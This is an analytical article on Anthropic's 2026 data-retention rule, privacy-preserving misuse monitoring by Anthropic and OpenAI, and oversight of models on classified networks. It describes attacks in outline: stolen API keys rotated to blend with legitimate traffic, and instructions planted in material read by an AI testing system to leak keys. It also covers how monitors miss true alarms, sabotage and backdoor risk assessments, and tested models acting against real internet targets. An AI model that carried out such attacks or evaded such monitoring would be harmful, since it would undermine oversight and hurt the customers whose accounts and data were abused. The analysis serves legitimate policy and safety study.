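Anthropic's retention rule for Covered Models took effect on 9 June 2026, when the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), which had made the most effort to avoid storage. They could keep ZDR for older models and limit the change to particular workspaces or, on Microsoft's cloud, to a separate subscription. Consumer plans were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

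Anthropic's main argument for retaining data was that it could detect espionage and data extortion campaigns only by linking requests. Anyone who got past Fable's extra safeguards would also have a model as capable as Mythos 5. In the launch announcement, quoted in the forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, Anthropic added that the stored data would help it reduce false positives, a reason customers might have welcomed. It promised to use the data only for safety work.

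By default, the developer's staff could not read the stored conversations. The developer would delete them automatically after 30 days unless its systems had flagged them or the law required it to keep them. Eligible organisations could add their own encryption keys and logs showing who had looked at their data.

#### Who declined

Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026) reports that the day after Fable 5 launched, Microsoft, which resells the model, told its own employees not to use it for work. Mentat is a small news digest and the item is brief, so it offers only weak evidence of Microsoft's reasons.

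Few other refusals are public, since companies seldom announce which software they have rejected. Anthropic later admitted that many customers in regulated industries found the terms difficult, which is better evidence that the problem was widespread. Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* had already predicted that firms working on cybersecurity or critical infrastructure might accept the exchange, but that regulated firms and those with sensitive intellectual property might not. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) advised clients on how to discuss the release with their boards.

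#### The objections

Confidentiality is the most serious objection. A law firm may have promised a client that no outsider will hold the client's documents, and an outsider holding a copy breaks that promise even if strict rules limit who can read it. While a copy exists, someone can steal it, leak it or demand it in court. Anthropic's controls reduce these risks but can fail. The exception for flagged text increases the risks for some customers. For example, a cyber classifier is likely to flag a bank's description of holes in its own defences, so Anthropic might keep that text for longer than 30 days.

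The contractual objection is that the rule applied even to customers who had signed ZDR agreements. Mentat calls the safety case and the contractual surprise equally real. Anthropic could fairly reply that nobody had to use Fable and that older models stayed on the old terms. But a software vendor that had promised forty hospitals that no model developer would store their data would have to renegotiate with all forty before offering them Fable. And staying with an older model puts a bank's security team at a disadvantage if attackers are using newer ones.

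The third objection is that the rule collects too much. A commenter in the forum thread argued that with a coding agent, "all traffic" is effectively the entire codebase a programmer works on. In the invented example above, 99,999 of every 100,000 accounts would have their text stored because of what the remaining one might do.

Storing only the flagged requests would be far less intrusive, and it would probably be enough for many kinds of abuse. It would not work against the attacks that Anthropic cites as its reason for the rule, because no classifier would flag their requests individually. The dispute therefore depends on how common such attacks are and how many of them Anthropic could catch some other way. As of June, Anthropic had published very little on either question.

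#### The August risk report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering events up to mid-July. In a passage quoted by Axios, the company predicted that the retention rule would be unpopular and could damage its business, especially if competitors did not adopt similar rules, but called the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

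Anthropic said it had seen, in real use, attackers take over customers' accounts or API keys and use them against the customers' own systems, data, employees or clients. It said it had caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the blogger's review, describes the passage on these attacks as the better-grounded half of the case for retention.

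This changes the argument because the customer is now the victim. A bank that objects to storage on its clients' behalf would also want to know if someone were using its key to rob them. But the review gives no number beyond "several", no dates and no description of an attack. A customer therefore can't tell whether 30 days of storage were necessary or a week would have been enough, or whether the victims might have spotted the activity in their own logs.

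The same report described a failure that both sides of the dispute could use. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran traffic from outside contractors who rate its models' answers, though not from customers, without the classifiers that block biological weapons requests. The same setting also switched off the logging of classifier flags. The failure covered roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to the review. Anthropic later ran a classifier over the transcripts it had kept, which flagged 62. Apart from deliberate safety tests, Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in those transcripts.

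Anthropic could carry out that check only because it had stored the text; under zero retention, it would have had no record of the unfiltered traffic to examine. However, the incident may also make a law firm less willing to trust Anthropic's access controls, since a different control was off for eleven months before anyone noticed.

In a second incident on the contractors' platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned about the problem from an outside tip, but contained it within 90 minutes of finding out.

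#### The September change of course

On 1 September, eighteen days after calling data retention essential, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let customers hold the monitoring data themselves. It still extended the default 30-day retention rule to Fable 5.2 when it designated that model in November.

The temporary ZDR option for the Fable models is the larger concession. It lets eligible customers run internal business applications without Anthropic storing the text it had said it needed, although Anthropic may withdraw the option, for instance after misuse. Anthropic presumably considers these customers unlikely to attack anyone. That is a reasonable assumption about their own staff, but it is less reassuring if someone steals a customer's keys, because the thief would be using the account of a company Anthropic has good reason to trust.

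### Stolen keys in Anthropic's threat report

Much better evidence about stolen keys came nine days later. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released on 10 September according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In several of them, the attackers ran Claude on keys belonging to Anthropic's business customers. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they don't show how common such operations are.

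One group of cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. The attackers also stole AI keys from the companies they broke into. They used one stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, and compromised a French retail chain. Anthropic says it banned accounts linked to the group and worked with the authorities and victims.

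In another case, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The activist wrote a program that searched public software packages for keys that companies had accidentally exposed. The program then switched between these keys, so the attacker's requests mixed with those of the legitimate owners. At least 14 of the 42 organisations the activist tracked suffered a break-in.

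This is the best published case for letting the developer monitor traffic across accounts. When an attacker rotates keys, each key's owner can see at most its own share of the campaign, perhaps a few dozen odd requests among thousands of normal ones. Only the developer receives all of the attacker's requests. Even so, the attack ran for a month, and Anthropic's account of the attack doesn't explain what first drew attention to it or how much of the harm came before that.

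A third attacker, a Russian speaker who had previously targeted hotel booking platforms, planted instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system would read. The system then exposed the vendor's keys for several developers' models. The attacker's software automatically switched to those keys, and within about four days it had tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies. The attacker wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

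Customers can also cause harm themselves. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites, with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. No single article would have revealed this, since rewriting news stories is ordinary work for an agency. Investigators used the sites' shared hosting to connect them to one account. Anthropic began investigating a separate case, a pro-Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic, after a tip from an outside research group, as it had with the contractors' key.

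The cases support the retention rule only indirectly, because the attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the rule doesn't cover. Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic reported no misuse of Fable or Mythos. It credits Mythos's safeguards with greatly reducing the model's ability to do harmful cyber work. Another possible reason is that Fable had been on sale for less than three months and was offline for almost three weeks of that time. Attackers did hide behind business customers, sometimes for weeks, but the cases don't show that storing text for 30 days would have stopped them sooner.

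### Missing error rates

No developer or cloud company appears to have published how often its monitoring misses an attack on a business customer or flags innocent work. They also do not seem to publish what share of flagged business text a person reads, how many customers they warn, or how long a stolen key is typically in use before they notice.

The closest available figures measure other things. Anthropic says its new cyber classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure covers only one technique. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against account bans and overturned about 1,700 bans. The implied error rate of about 3% covers only people who appealed, and it leaves out requests that Anthropic blocked without banning anyone, which security teams complain about more often.

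In the monitoring of Anthropic's own staff, an automated second stage filters the first stage's alarms, and researchers then read about 50 of the remaining cases a week. According to thezvi, the filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms.

If ten of a million business accounts were under attack, a first stage that caught nine of them and wrongly flagged one innocent account in a thousand would produce about 1,000 false alarms, far too many for a small team with access to confidential text. A filter as strict as Anthropic's internal one would reduce the false alarms to five or six. If it also discarded five of the nine real alarms, reviewers would have about ten cases to read, and six of the ten attacks would continue. A less strict filter would catch more attacks, but Anthropic's staff would have to read more of its customers'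 confidential work.

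## Safety monitoring when the customer keeps the data

Anthropic and OpenAI have each designed a monitoring system that keeps the text under the customer's control. Automated software looks for patterns across many requests, and the developer's staff receive only a safety signal. Both systems rely on the customer's own staff being able to read confidential text. A bank's security staff, for example, can do so without breaking a promise to the bank's clients.

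Anthropic's system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta on 23 November 2026 after private tests by the investment firm Bridgewater, the software company Salesforce and the payments company Stripe, according to *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* by Abdullahi. OpenAI previewed its system, Private Safety Processing, in August.

Neither company seems to have published an account of a real alert, so the following example, meant to illustrate both companies' monitoring, is invented. A thief steals a bank's API key and spends three days using it to look for a way into a supplier's network. Each request resembles ordinary security work, and the real-time classifiers let it through.

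### An alert in Anthropic's system

Suppose the bank uses Claude Platform, Anthropic's own API service. The bank's prompts and the model's answers go to a storage account that the bank rents from Amazon or Google, and Anthropic promptly deletes its temporary copies. The stored records can also include the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's documentation. The bank holds the encryption keys, decides who has access and keeps the audit logs.

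Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Bloomberg's Metz that the customer must keep the text for 30 days and that Anthropic's software does "occasional 15-minute scans" of it (*Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). That could mean that each scan lasts 15 minutes or that each covers 15 minutes of traffic. On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed Claude, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

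The software looks for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen keys. It also looks for agents that go beyond what their users intended, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

When the monitoring system detects the thief's pattern, it creates a record called a Safety Case, which lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts, but none of their text. The bank can send this record to the system that collects its other security alerts. Anthropic also gets an alert, but can't open the transcripts.

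The bank's staff then review the flagged transcripts and report back to Anthropic, which Abdullahi says they should do within seven calendar days. Exame reports that customers can't directly read the protected format used to store the records, so it is unclear how staff open the transcripts. They may have to match the ID numbers against the bank's own logs, in which case a bank that keeps no logs would have little to review.

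The bank can cancel the stolen key immediately. Anthropic's usage policy still applies, so the company could presumably suspend the account as well. It is unknown whether Anthropic would do so based on an alert alone, or what happens if seven days pass without an answer.

The beta has some large gaps. On Claude Platform it covers requests sent through the Messages API, the standard interface for prompts. It does not cover uploaded files, batch results, code execution containers or sessions of Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for hosting customers' agents. It also excludes workspaces in HIPAA mode, so an American hospital that relies on that mode for patient data can't use the new system in those workspaces. In September Anthropic promised support for Claude Code and Claude Enterprise, but neither is on Help Net Security's November list of supported products.

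### The same alert in OpenAI's system

Under Private Safety Processing, the bank would keep its prompts and answers on infrastructure it controls. In August OpenAI was also developing an option in which OpenAI would store the text and the bank would control the encryption keys. OpenAI's staff would have no copy of the keys. OpenAI's preview does not specify where the analysis runs or how long the text must remain available for it.

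When the software detects the thief's pattern, the bank receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI uses these to decide whether to act against the account. The bank can investigate using its own records. It can also choose to share text with OpenAI to appeal, explain legitimate work or help investigate confirmed abuse. The preview sets no deadline for any of these steps.

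Anthropic therefore asks the customer to respond to every case, whereas OpenAI leaves it to the customer to get in touch. A bank has good reason to contact OpenAI if OpenAI has restricted its account by mistake, but much less reason to report a false alarm that had no consequences. OpenAI will therefore probably hear about only a fraction of its false alarms.

#### The white paper and the rollout

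OpenAI said it would publish a technical white paper in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that until then no outsider could check the main claim, that the system finds patterns across conversations without anyone at OpenAI reading them. The paper does not appear to have come out by late November.

The rollout may have started on time. A Russian news report, *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), says it began in September, though OpenAI does not seem to have confirmed this. The Next Web cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers. The Next Web also lists Abridge, which makes note-writing software for doctors, among the companies that helped shape the system.

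On 25 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a small test of Private Inference, a companion to Private Safety Processing, which limits what OpenAI's staff can see of stored text. Private Inference is meant to hide the text from OpenAI even while the model is working on it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), OpenAI presents the two on its product page as parts of one package for businesses, Private Intelligence.

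OpenAI's Private Inference uses confidential computing, in which a program runs in a sealed part of the hardware that the machine's operator can't read. Through a step called attestation, the hardware can also provide a signed statement of which software it is running, so a customer can check it before sending any data. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI calls these sealed areas "attested confidential environments". OpenAI has not disclosed the technical details, test customers, launch date or price, according to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*.

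### The two designs side by side

"Unknown" marks points that neither the companies' announcements nor the press coverage settles.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Customer's cloud account, for 30 days | Customer's infrastructure; storage at OpenAI in development. Period unknown |
| Keys | Customer | Customer, for text stored at OpenAI; otherwise unknown |
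| Where the analysis runs | In the cloud company's environment on Bedrock and Google-managed Claude; otherwise unknown | Unknown |
| Human review by the developer | None, if the customer opts for fully automated review | None, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |
| What the developer receives | An alert and monitoring metadata, without text | Category and severity |
| What the customer receives | Safety Case with category, status and transcript IDs | Full alert; exact contents unknown |
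| Who investigates | Customer, which reports back within seven days | Customer, if it wishes |
| Who can suspend access | Customer can cancel keys; Anthropic can enforce its policy, but what an alert alone would trigger is unknown | Customer can cancel keys; OpenAI can act on the signal |
| Appeals | Unknown | Customer may send text to OpenAI; deadlines and who decides are unknown |
| Optional parts | Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys, fully automated review | Choice of storage, once OpenAI offers both |
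| Availability | Public beta for eligible organisations; Microsoft Foundry to follow | Early customers; wider release date unknown |
| Price | No charge from Anthropic; customer pays its cloud costs | Unknown |

A customer can choose some of the optional parts without the others. If a company stores its own data but doesn't choose fully automated review, Anthropic's staff may still read its flagged text. A law firm would want to check all three settings before telling clients that no outsider reads their documents.

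### What a category and a severity can show

Suppose a retailer's account, normally used to write product descriptions, triggers the signal "cyber misuse, high severity". That may be enough to justify a phone call to the retailer or a temporary limit on the account. But the developer can't tell from the signal whether the model helped or refused, which wording got past the safeguards, or whether someone was running an authorised test. To correct the model, the developer would usually need the exchange itself.

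Signals can be more useful in aggregate. If alerts about cyberattacks double across many customers in the week after a new model's release, the developer has a reason to look for a new jailbreak. It could then try to reproduce the problem with its own prompts.

Bulk signals might also help against a thief who switches between keys stolen from several companies, like the French-speaking activist in Anthropic's September threat report. But it is unclear whether Anthropic's new system can compare text held by different customers. If it can't, Anthropic would have to piece the attack together from the times and categories of separate alerts, and would miss any company whose share of the attack was too small to trigger one.

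Anthropic is also giving up data it had hoped would help reduce false positives. Help Net Security reports that, under the new system, Anthropic won't use the customer's stored text to train models or classifiers. This protects the customer's privacy, but it makes Anthropic depend on other traffic, its own tests and whatever customers choose to send.

And neither system would produce an alert about the missing penicillin allergy.

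### Fifty alerts, 45 of them false

Suppose a bank receives 50 alerts in a month, of which 30 are low-severity alerts about cyber misuse and 20 are high-severity. The bank's staff investigate all of them and find that 45 are false and five, all high-severity, are real. How much the developer can correct depends on what the bank sends back.

| What the bank shares | What the developer knows | What it can correct |
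|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 alerts, 30 low and 20 high | Very little; it can compare the bank's total with other banks' |
| A verdict on each alert | 10% were real: none of the 30 low, 5 of the 20 high | The threshold for low-severity alerts |
| Verdicts and selected text | The same, plus what set off some of the alerts | The classifier, and possibly the model's own safeguards |

If the bank shares nothing, the developer can't tell whether frequent alerts mean that the bank is under heavy attack or that the classifier is too sensitive to banks' traffic. It may find indirect clues. For example, if the bank replaces an API key the morning after an alert, the alert was probably real. But a developer that judged customers by their number of alerts could easily treat this bank as a risk because its security team is busy.

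Based on the verdicts, the developer could stop sending low-severity alerts. The bank would then get 20 alerts instead of 50, and a quarter of them would be real. But the evidence for this change is weaker than it seems, because even if one low-severity alert in ten were real, a run of 30 false ones would occur about 4% of the time. The developer would want verdicts from many more customers before changing the threshold for everyone.

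The text of a false alarm can show what caused it. For example, the bank might send the developer three of the false alarms, with the names of its systems removed, that all come from a weekly scan of the bank's own servers. The developer could then write similar harmless examples and train the classifier on them. If the bank also shares one of the five real cases, the developer can see where the model should have refused. But the bank will probably choose the least sensitive examples, and the remaining false alarms may have other causes.

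Even complete answers about the 50 alerts would not cover attacks that triggered no alert. If the bank later found a sixth attack in its own records, the developer would learn of it only if the bank sent a problem report.

Customers' seven-day replies to Anthropic could show on a large scale how often alerts are false, if each reply states whether the alert was real. That would be far better evidence about false alarms than any developer has published. Anthropic noted in September that human reviewers add value by confirming misuse and clearing false positives. Under the new system, the customer employs the reviewer, so the reply is the only part of the reviewer's judgement that Anthropic is sure to receive.

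### How well the privacy claims hold up

Both companies stress that their employees can't see the text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects that this assurance doesn't cover their systems. Software written by the developer has to decrypt text to scan it, wherever the text is stored. The article adds that neither company has disclosed its criteria for classifying content as unsafe. Customers therefore can't predict what the software will flag, or easily tell if an update makes it flag more.

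One answer from the companies is to automate the monitoring, which Sholto Douglas of Anthropic described as "done via automated systems we provide to you". A program that returns only a category and a severity exposes much less than an employee who reads the text, and most customers already run other companies' software on confidential data. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in the abstract of the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can give stronger and more auditable guarantees than a company's policy alone.

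That argument is reasonable if outsiders can inspect the result. Attestation proves which program is running, but somebody still has to examine the program to find out what it sends back, and repeat the check after each update. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved challenges, along with appeals, incidents and the question of whom each part of the system has to trust.

A recent case shows why outside checks matter. Abdullahi reports that OpenRouter, which passes prompts on to many companies' models, dropped three AI providers and removed 125 endpoints from its list of zero-retention options. It did so after outside researchers found that some prompts had been exposed or sent through undisclosed third parties. Abdullahi does not report any involvement by Anthropic or OpenAI.

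According to DeepLearning.AI's article, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published an independent audit of its design by early September, and none appears to have been published since. Some customers praise the systems. Omar Santos, an engineer at Cisco, told Help Net Security that Anthropic's design keeps companies in control of their data without abandoning safety. In Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*, Zach Powers, the security chief at Abridge, credits OpenAI with listening and acting. Both men offer informed opinions about the design and the working relationship, but no measurements of how often either system catches an attack.

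#### A new store of confidential text

Under full zero data retention, a law firm could arrange for nobody to keep its prompts. To use Claude Fable under Anthropic's new system, the firm has to keep 30 days of prompts and answers itself. That is probably safer than leaving them with Anthropic, but an attacker could still steal the firm's copy, or a court could demand it.

In *The New York Times*'s copyright suit, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention because it had never kept their data. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, neither company has addressed whether someone suing the developer could obtain logs stored by a customer.

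### When the customer doesn't investigate

The new systems let customers control the review, but customers also have to do it. Help Net Security pointed out in September that a regulated company now has to staff the queue of alerts. At 20 minutes each, the 50 alerts in the example would take almost 17 hours to review, including 15 hours spent on false alarms. A large bank can afford the staff for this, but a small clinic may not be able to, and tired reviewers at any organisation may start closing cases without reading them.

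A customer that uses the full seven days may also discover an attack only after it is over. The Russian-speaking attacker in Anthropic's threat report tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies within four days. The real-time classifiers continue to block openly harmful requests during the seven days, and a customer can cancel a stolen key as soon as it reads the alert. Both companies also receive their own signal, so either could call a customer that seems to be ignoring a serious case, though neither has said publicly that it will.

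Large customers wanted this responsibility. Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief at Wells Fargo, told Anthropic that the bank keeps custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection", which lets the bank meet its obligations. A bank that already monitors its own staff can add alerts about Claude to its existing queue.

### When the reviewer is the culprit

The division works less well if the person misusing the model also controls the review. An administrator who uses a company's account to attack a competitor might be able to mark the alert as false or change who can read the logs. Sometimes the whole company is responsible. For example, Anthropic linked a French advertising agency to about 70 fake news sites, and under the new system that agency would have received the alerts about itself.

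The developer's copy of the signal is a partial safeguard, because an insider can't delete what Anthropic or OpenAI has already received. But without the text, the developer can't tell an insider's false verdict from an honest one. OpenAI can restrict an account based on the signal alone, at the risk of punishing an innocent customer. Anthropic's enforcement systems still apply, and it limits the new system to organisations it considers eligible. Anthropic says that applying doesn't guarantee access.

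Customers can reduce the risk themselves by sending alerts to a team that doesn't use the model and by keeping audit logs that the model's administrators can't edit. Anthropic's design lets customers do both, but nothing in its public description requires either.

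## Government networks and customised models

A developer may receive nothing from a model on a classified government network, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI still receive a signal of possible problems when a bank holds its own monitoring data. The government network is cut off from the public internet, and its users often can't tell outsiders what they asked the model. The model may also differ from the public version, so a fault in one may not appear in the other.

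Suppose an intelligence analyst asks a model to summarise a report. The report attributes a claim to a source of unknown reliability, but the summary presents the claim as fact. To tell the developer, someone has to describe the fault to people outside the network without revealing what the report was about.

### Claude Gov and other altered models

In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Anthropic expected agencies to use them for intelligence analysis, threat assessment, operational support and strategic planning, and that some agencies already had them.

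Anthropic's February 2026 report on catastrophic risks lists Claude Gov among the company's models. The Claude Gov models had extra training for national security work, for example to refuse fewer requests. They ran on two classified clouds, AWS Secret Cloud and AWS Top Secret Cloud. Users needed at least a Secret clearance and had to work from an accredited network. Anthropic wrote that the models had various uses and that "we do not currently monitor usage".

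The most capable version was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was weaker than Anthropic's best public model at the time. Anthropic had tested this version's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) and found it similar to that of the public Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic listed the alignment of the other versions as unknown.

The inventory has a separate entry for other models that Anthropic or its customers had fine-tuned. Customers could use them through Anthropic directly or on Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic listed their alignment as "Not evaluated". The most capable were based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and few people used them. Anthropic considers many models with limited abilities or limited use to be low-risk almost regardless of their alignment. This is a sensible way to judge catastrophic risk, but it can't be used to judge whether a bank's fine-tuned Haiku would misread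 a loan application.

The same Risk Report warns that even a small amount of fine-tuning can significantly change a model's behaviour. Anthropic would have to repeat at least some of its tests before the report's conclusions could cover a newly fine-tuned model released for broad use. Very small changes to a model Anthropic has already tested are exempt. In an earlier pilot assessment with similar limits, Anthropic (2025) found that its conclusions about Claude Opus 4 also covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5, which later became the base for Claude Gov.

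### How Anthropic tested Claude Gov

For the Sonnet 4.5 version of Claude Gov, Anthropic relied on an automated behavioural audit, in which one AI model acts as an investigator and puts the tested model through simulated situations. The investigator was a version of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had trained to refuse less. Because of infrastructure limits, the setup was somewhat simpler than the one Anthropic used for its latest public models, but Anthropic did not think this made the test much weaker.

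Claude Gov was significantly more willing than the ordinary model to help with tasks that would normally count as misuse, sometimes more than Anthropic had intended. Anthropic found little or no change in deception or sabotage. It also found that many measures of the model's character declined slightly but stayed within the range of earlier models.

Claude Gov also mentioned less often that it might be in a test, though it may not have recognised fewer tests. Anthropic had seen the same drop in another model trained to refuse less, and explained that models tend to mention testing when they refuse a request. A model that rarely refuses therefore has fewer occasions to mention it.

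Anthropic concluded that it had no specific concern about sabotage by Claude Gov. It justified the light test by arguing that most of its evidence about the public Sonnet 4.5 should also apply to a slightly altered version. This is reasonable, but the audit found that the extra training had unintended effects. Anthropic considered the model's greater willingness to help largely irrelevant to sabotage, because sabotage means the model causing harm on its own. That willingness is more relevant to misuse by people, so a developer has more reason to know how people use a model that refuses less.

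### Could a model distort government decisions?

The February report covers eight ways a model might contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, including by undermining decisions within major governments. Anthropic gives three reasons for thinking this risk is low.

The most important evidence is that Anthropic has found no sign that Opus 4.6, its main model at the time, has goals that would lead it to sabotage a government. Anthropic considers this evidence largely sufficient, because a model would have to act often and in many contexts to distort decisions. It has also run a few "very lightweight" tests of how models behave when they manage government information. However, it acknowledges that it sees little of how governments use its models, which makes it harder to design realistic tests. It might therefore miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that an adversary has planted in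 a model to appear only in certain circumstances.

Anthropic also expects governments, especially legislatures and other senior decision-making bodies, to adopt AI cautiously, and rates this caution as a moderate protection. Intelligence agencies may be less cautious than legislatures, since some were using Claude Gov by June 2025, although using a model to sort documents is very different from letting it influence a decision about war.

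Anthropic rates monitoring as only a weak protection. It thinks government staff would have a fairly good chance of noticing steps towards a catastrophe, either in the model's visible reasoning or because its recommendations were clumsy or hard to explain. Staff might catch an absurd recommendation this way, but the analyst's summary is neither clumsy nor hard to explain, and a hundred summaries like it could make a weak case look strong.

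Anthropic also lists circumstances that would cast doubt on its conclusions. One is credible evidence that a major government where Claude is deployed relies so heavily on any language model that the model could strongly influence high-stakes decisions. Without monitoring, Anthropic would probably learn of such reliance only from a customer or a journalist. Another is the release of a new model in a setting where one of the eight dangers clearly applies and fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model does. The report does not specify whether government staff count towards the 25. If they don't, a new model on an unmonitored classified network could easily meet that condition.

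### What changed in August

Anthropic's second Risk Report cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised the estimated risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models with some or all of their safeguards removed. In 10 of 122 runs of one exercise, a model acted against real targets on the internet, according to a blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

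Harm to government decisions is still one of the eight dangers, according to thezvi. The blogger's review describes Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff in detail but does not mention Claude Gov. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic now monitors Claude Gov or has tested the versions whose alignment it listed as unknown in February.

Monitoring inside Anthropic has grown. In February an AI supervisor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produced for most employees. By July another monitor checked every output with visible reasoning from the most common agent software, again for most employees. But coverage was still patchy. Anthropic sampled only 0.2% of the category of traffic that included the cyber incidents behind the higher rating.

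The Next Web reported that Anthropic also downgraded one of its February safety verdicts. Because of the eleven-month gap in its contractors' classifiers, Anthropic now considers the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to have been "low" at the time, not "very low". Anthropic could inspect the contractors' traffic, and it would be even less likely to find a similar fault on a network it doesn't monitor.

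### OpenAI's terms for classified work

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes terms for using its models in classified environments. The Department of War is the current administration's name for the Defense Department. OpenAI published the terms on 28 February and added stricter wording on surveillance on 2 March.

OpenAI provides the models only through a cloud, not on devices such as drones. It does not supply versions without safety training, and it runs and updates its own safeguards, including classifiers. Security-cleared OpenAI engineers help the department use the models, and cleared safety and alignment researchers are also involved. Staff with a security clearance, which is government permission to see secret material, can't share that material with colleagues who lack one.

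The table compares these terms with what Anthropic has published about Claude Gov.

| | OpenAI's agreement | Claude Gov, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Keeps its safety training | Extra training to refuse fewer requests |
| Safeguards during use | Classifiers and other systems that OpenAI runs | Unknown |
| Monitoring by the developer | OpenAI says it can check that the department respects its limits | None |
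| Cleared staff from the developer | Engineers and safety researchers | Unknown |
| What those staff may report back | Unknown | Unknown |

OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It accuses other developers of weakening their safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies. Anthropic's February inventory partly supports that criticism. However, OpenAI is describing its own contract and a rival's, and outsiders can't inspect either system.

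The contract clauses that OpenAI quotes cover what the department may do with the models, but not access to logs or what cleared staff may tell their colleagues. OpenAI says its researchers will help improve its systems over time. The researchers might be able to fix a classifier inside the classified environment, but it is unclear whether they could share what they learned with the team that trains the public model.

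OpenAI's claim that it can verify the limits independently also warrants some caution. For example, its contract prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, but a request to rank names by suspicious behaviour might look the same whether the people were foreign soldiers or residents of Ohio. A classifier could flag the request, but someone with a security clearance would probably have to find out who was on the list and why.

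If the department broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract, but it would then no longer see how the department uses the models. A developer could also lose this information if the department switched providers. In its statement on a dispute with the department, Anthropic said it wanted to keep supplying Claude with two safeguards in place, which OpenAI described as limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic offered to help with a smooth transition if the department chose another provider.

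### Why governments limit what a supplier can see

An agency's prompts can reveal what it knows, how it found out and whom it is watching. Even a list of request times could show that an office worked all night before an operation. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) describes the balance governments must strike between using AI against foreign threats and protecting sensitive data and classified work.

A supplier's copy would give foreign spies another target. Anthropic acknowledges that its protections for model weights are not designed to stop state attackers who use new techniques. Customer data may have different protections, but an agency would still have good reason to keep its text off a company's servers.

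Governments may also not want a private company judging their operations. A supplier that sees how an agency uses a model can object, restrict access or tell the public. That gives the agency a reason for secrecy, but people who worry about abuse would consider it a reason for more oversight.

Anthropic has found abuse by governments when it could see the traffic. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports on a single religious affairs intelligence office in China that had replaced many teams of analysts and, with an AI assistant, produced thousands of investigations a month. Chinese government users also had Claude rate how politically sensitive social media posts were, then chose possible targets for measures such as coercive questioning. If an agency did something similar on a classified network that Anthropic didn't monitor, Anthropic would have no traffic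 to check.

#### Police data in the EU

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It does apply to the police, but under recital 155, reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, post-market monitoring should not cover the sensitive operational data of law enforcement deployers. Data falls into this category if it relates to preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes and disclosing it could jeopardise criminal proceedings. Recitals explain a law and aren't binding by themselves, but the Act's duties for deployers contain a matching exception.

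Suppose a police force uses a high-risk system to assess witness statements, and the system sometimes overlooks the word "not". The force can withhold the statements if sharing them could endanger a trial. It could still tell the vendor that the system had misread 3 of 200 statements without revealing anything about a case. The vendor would then know about the fault, but would have to write its own test statements to find the cause.

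### What can replace usage data

Developers and governments have four main substitutes for usage data. Each can miss a fault if someone alters the model or starts using it for different work.

| Substitute | What it can show | If the model has been altered | If the use has shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
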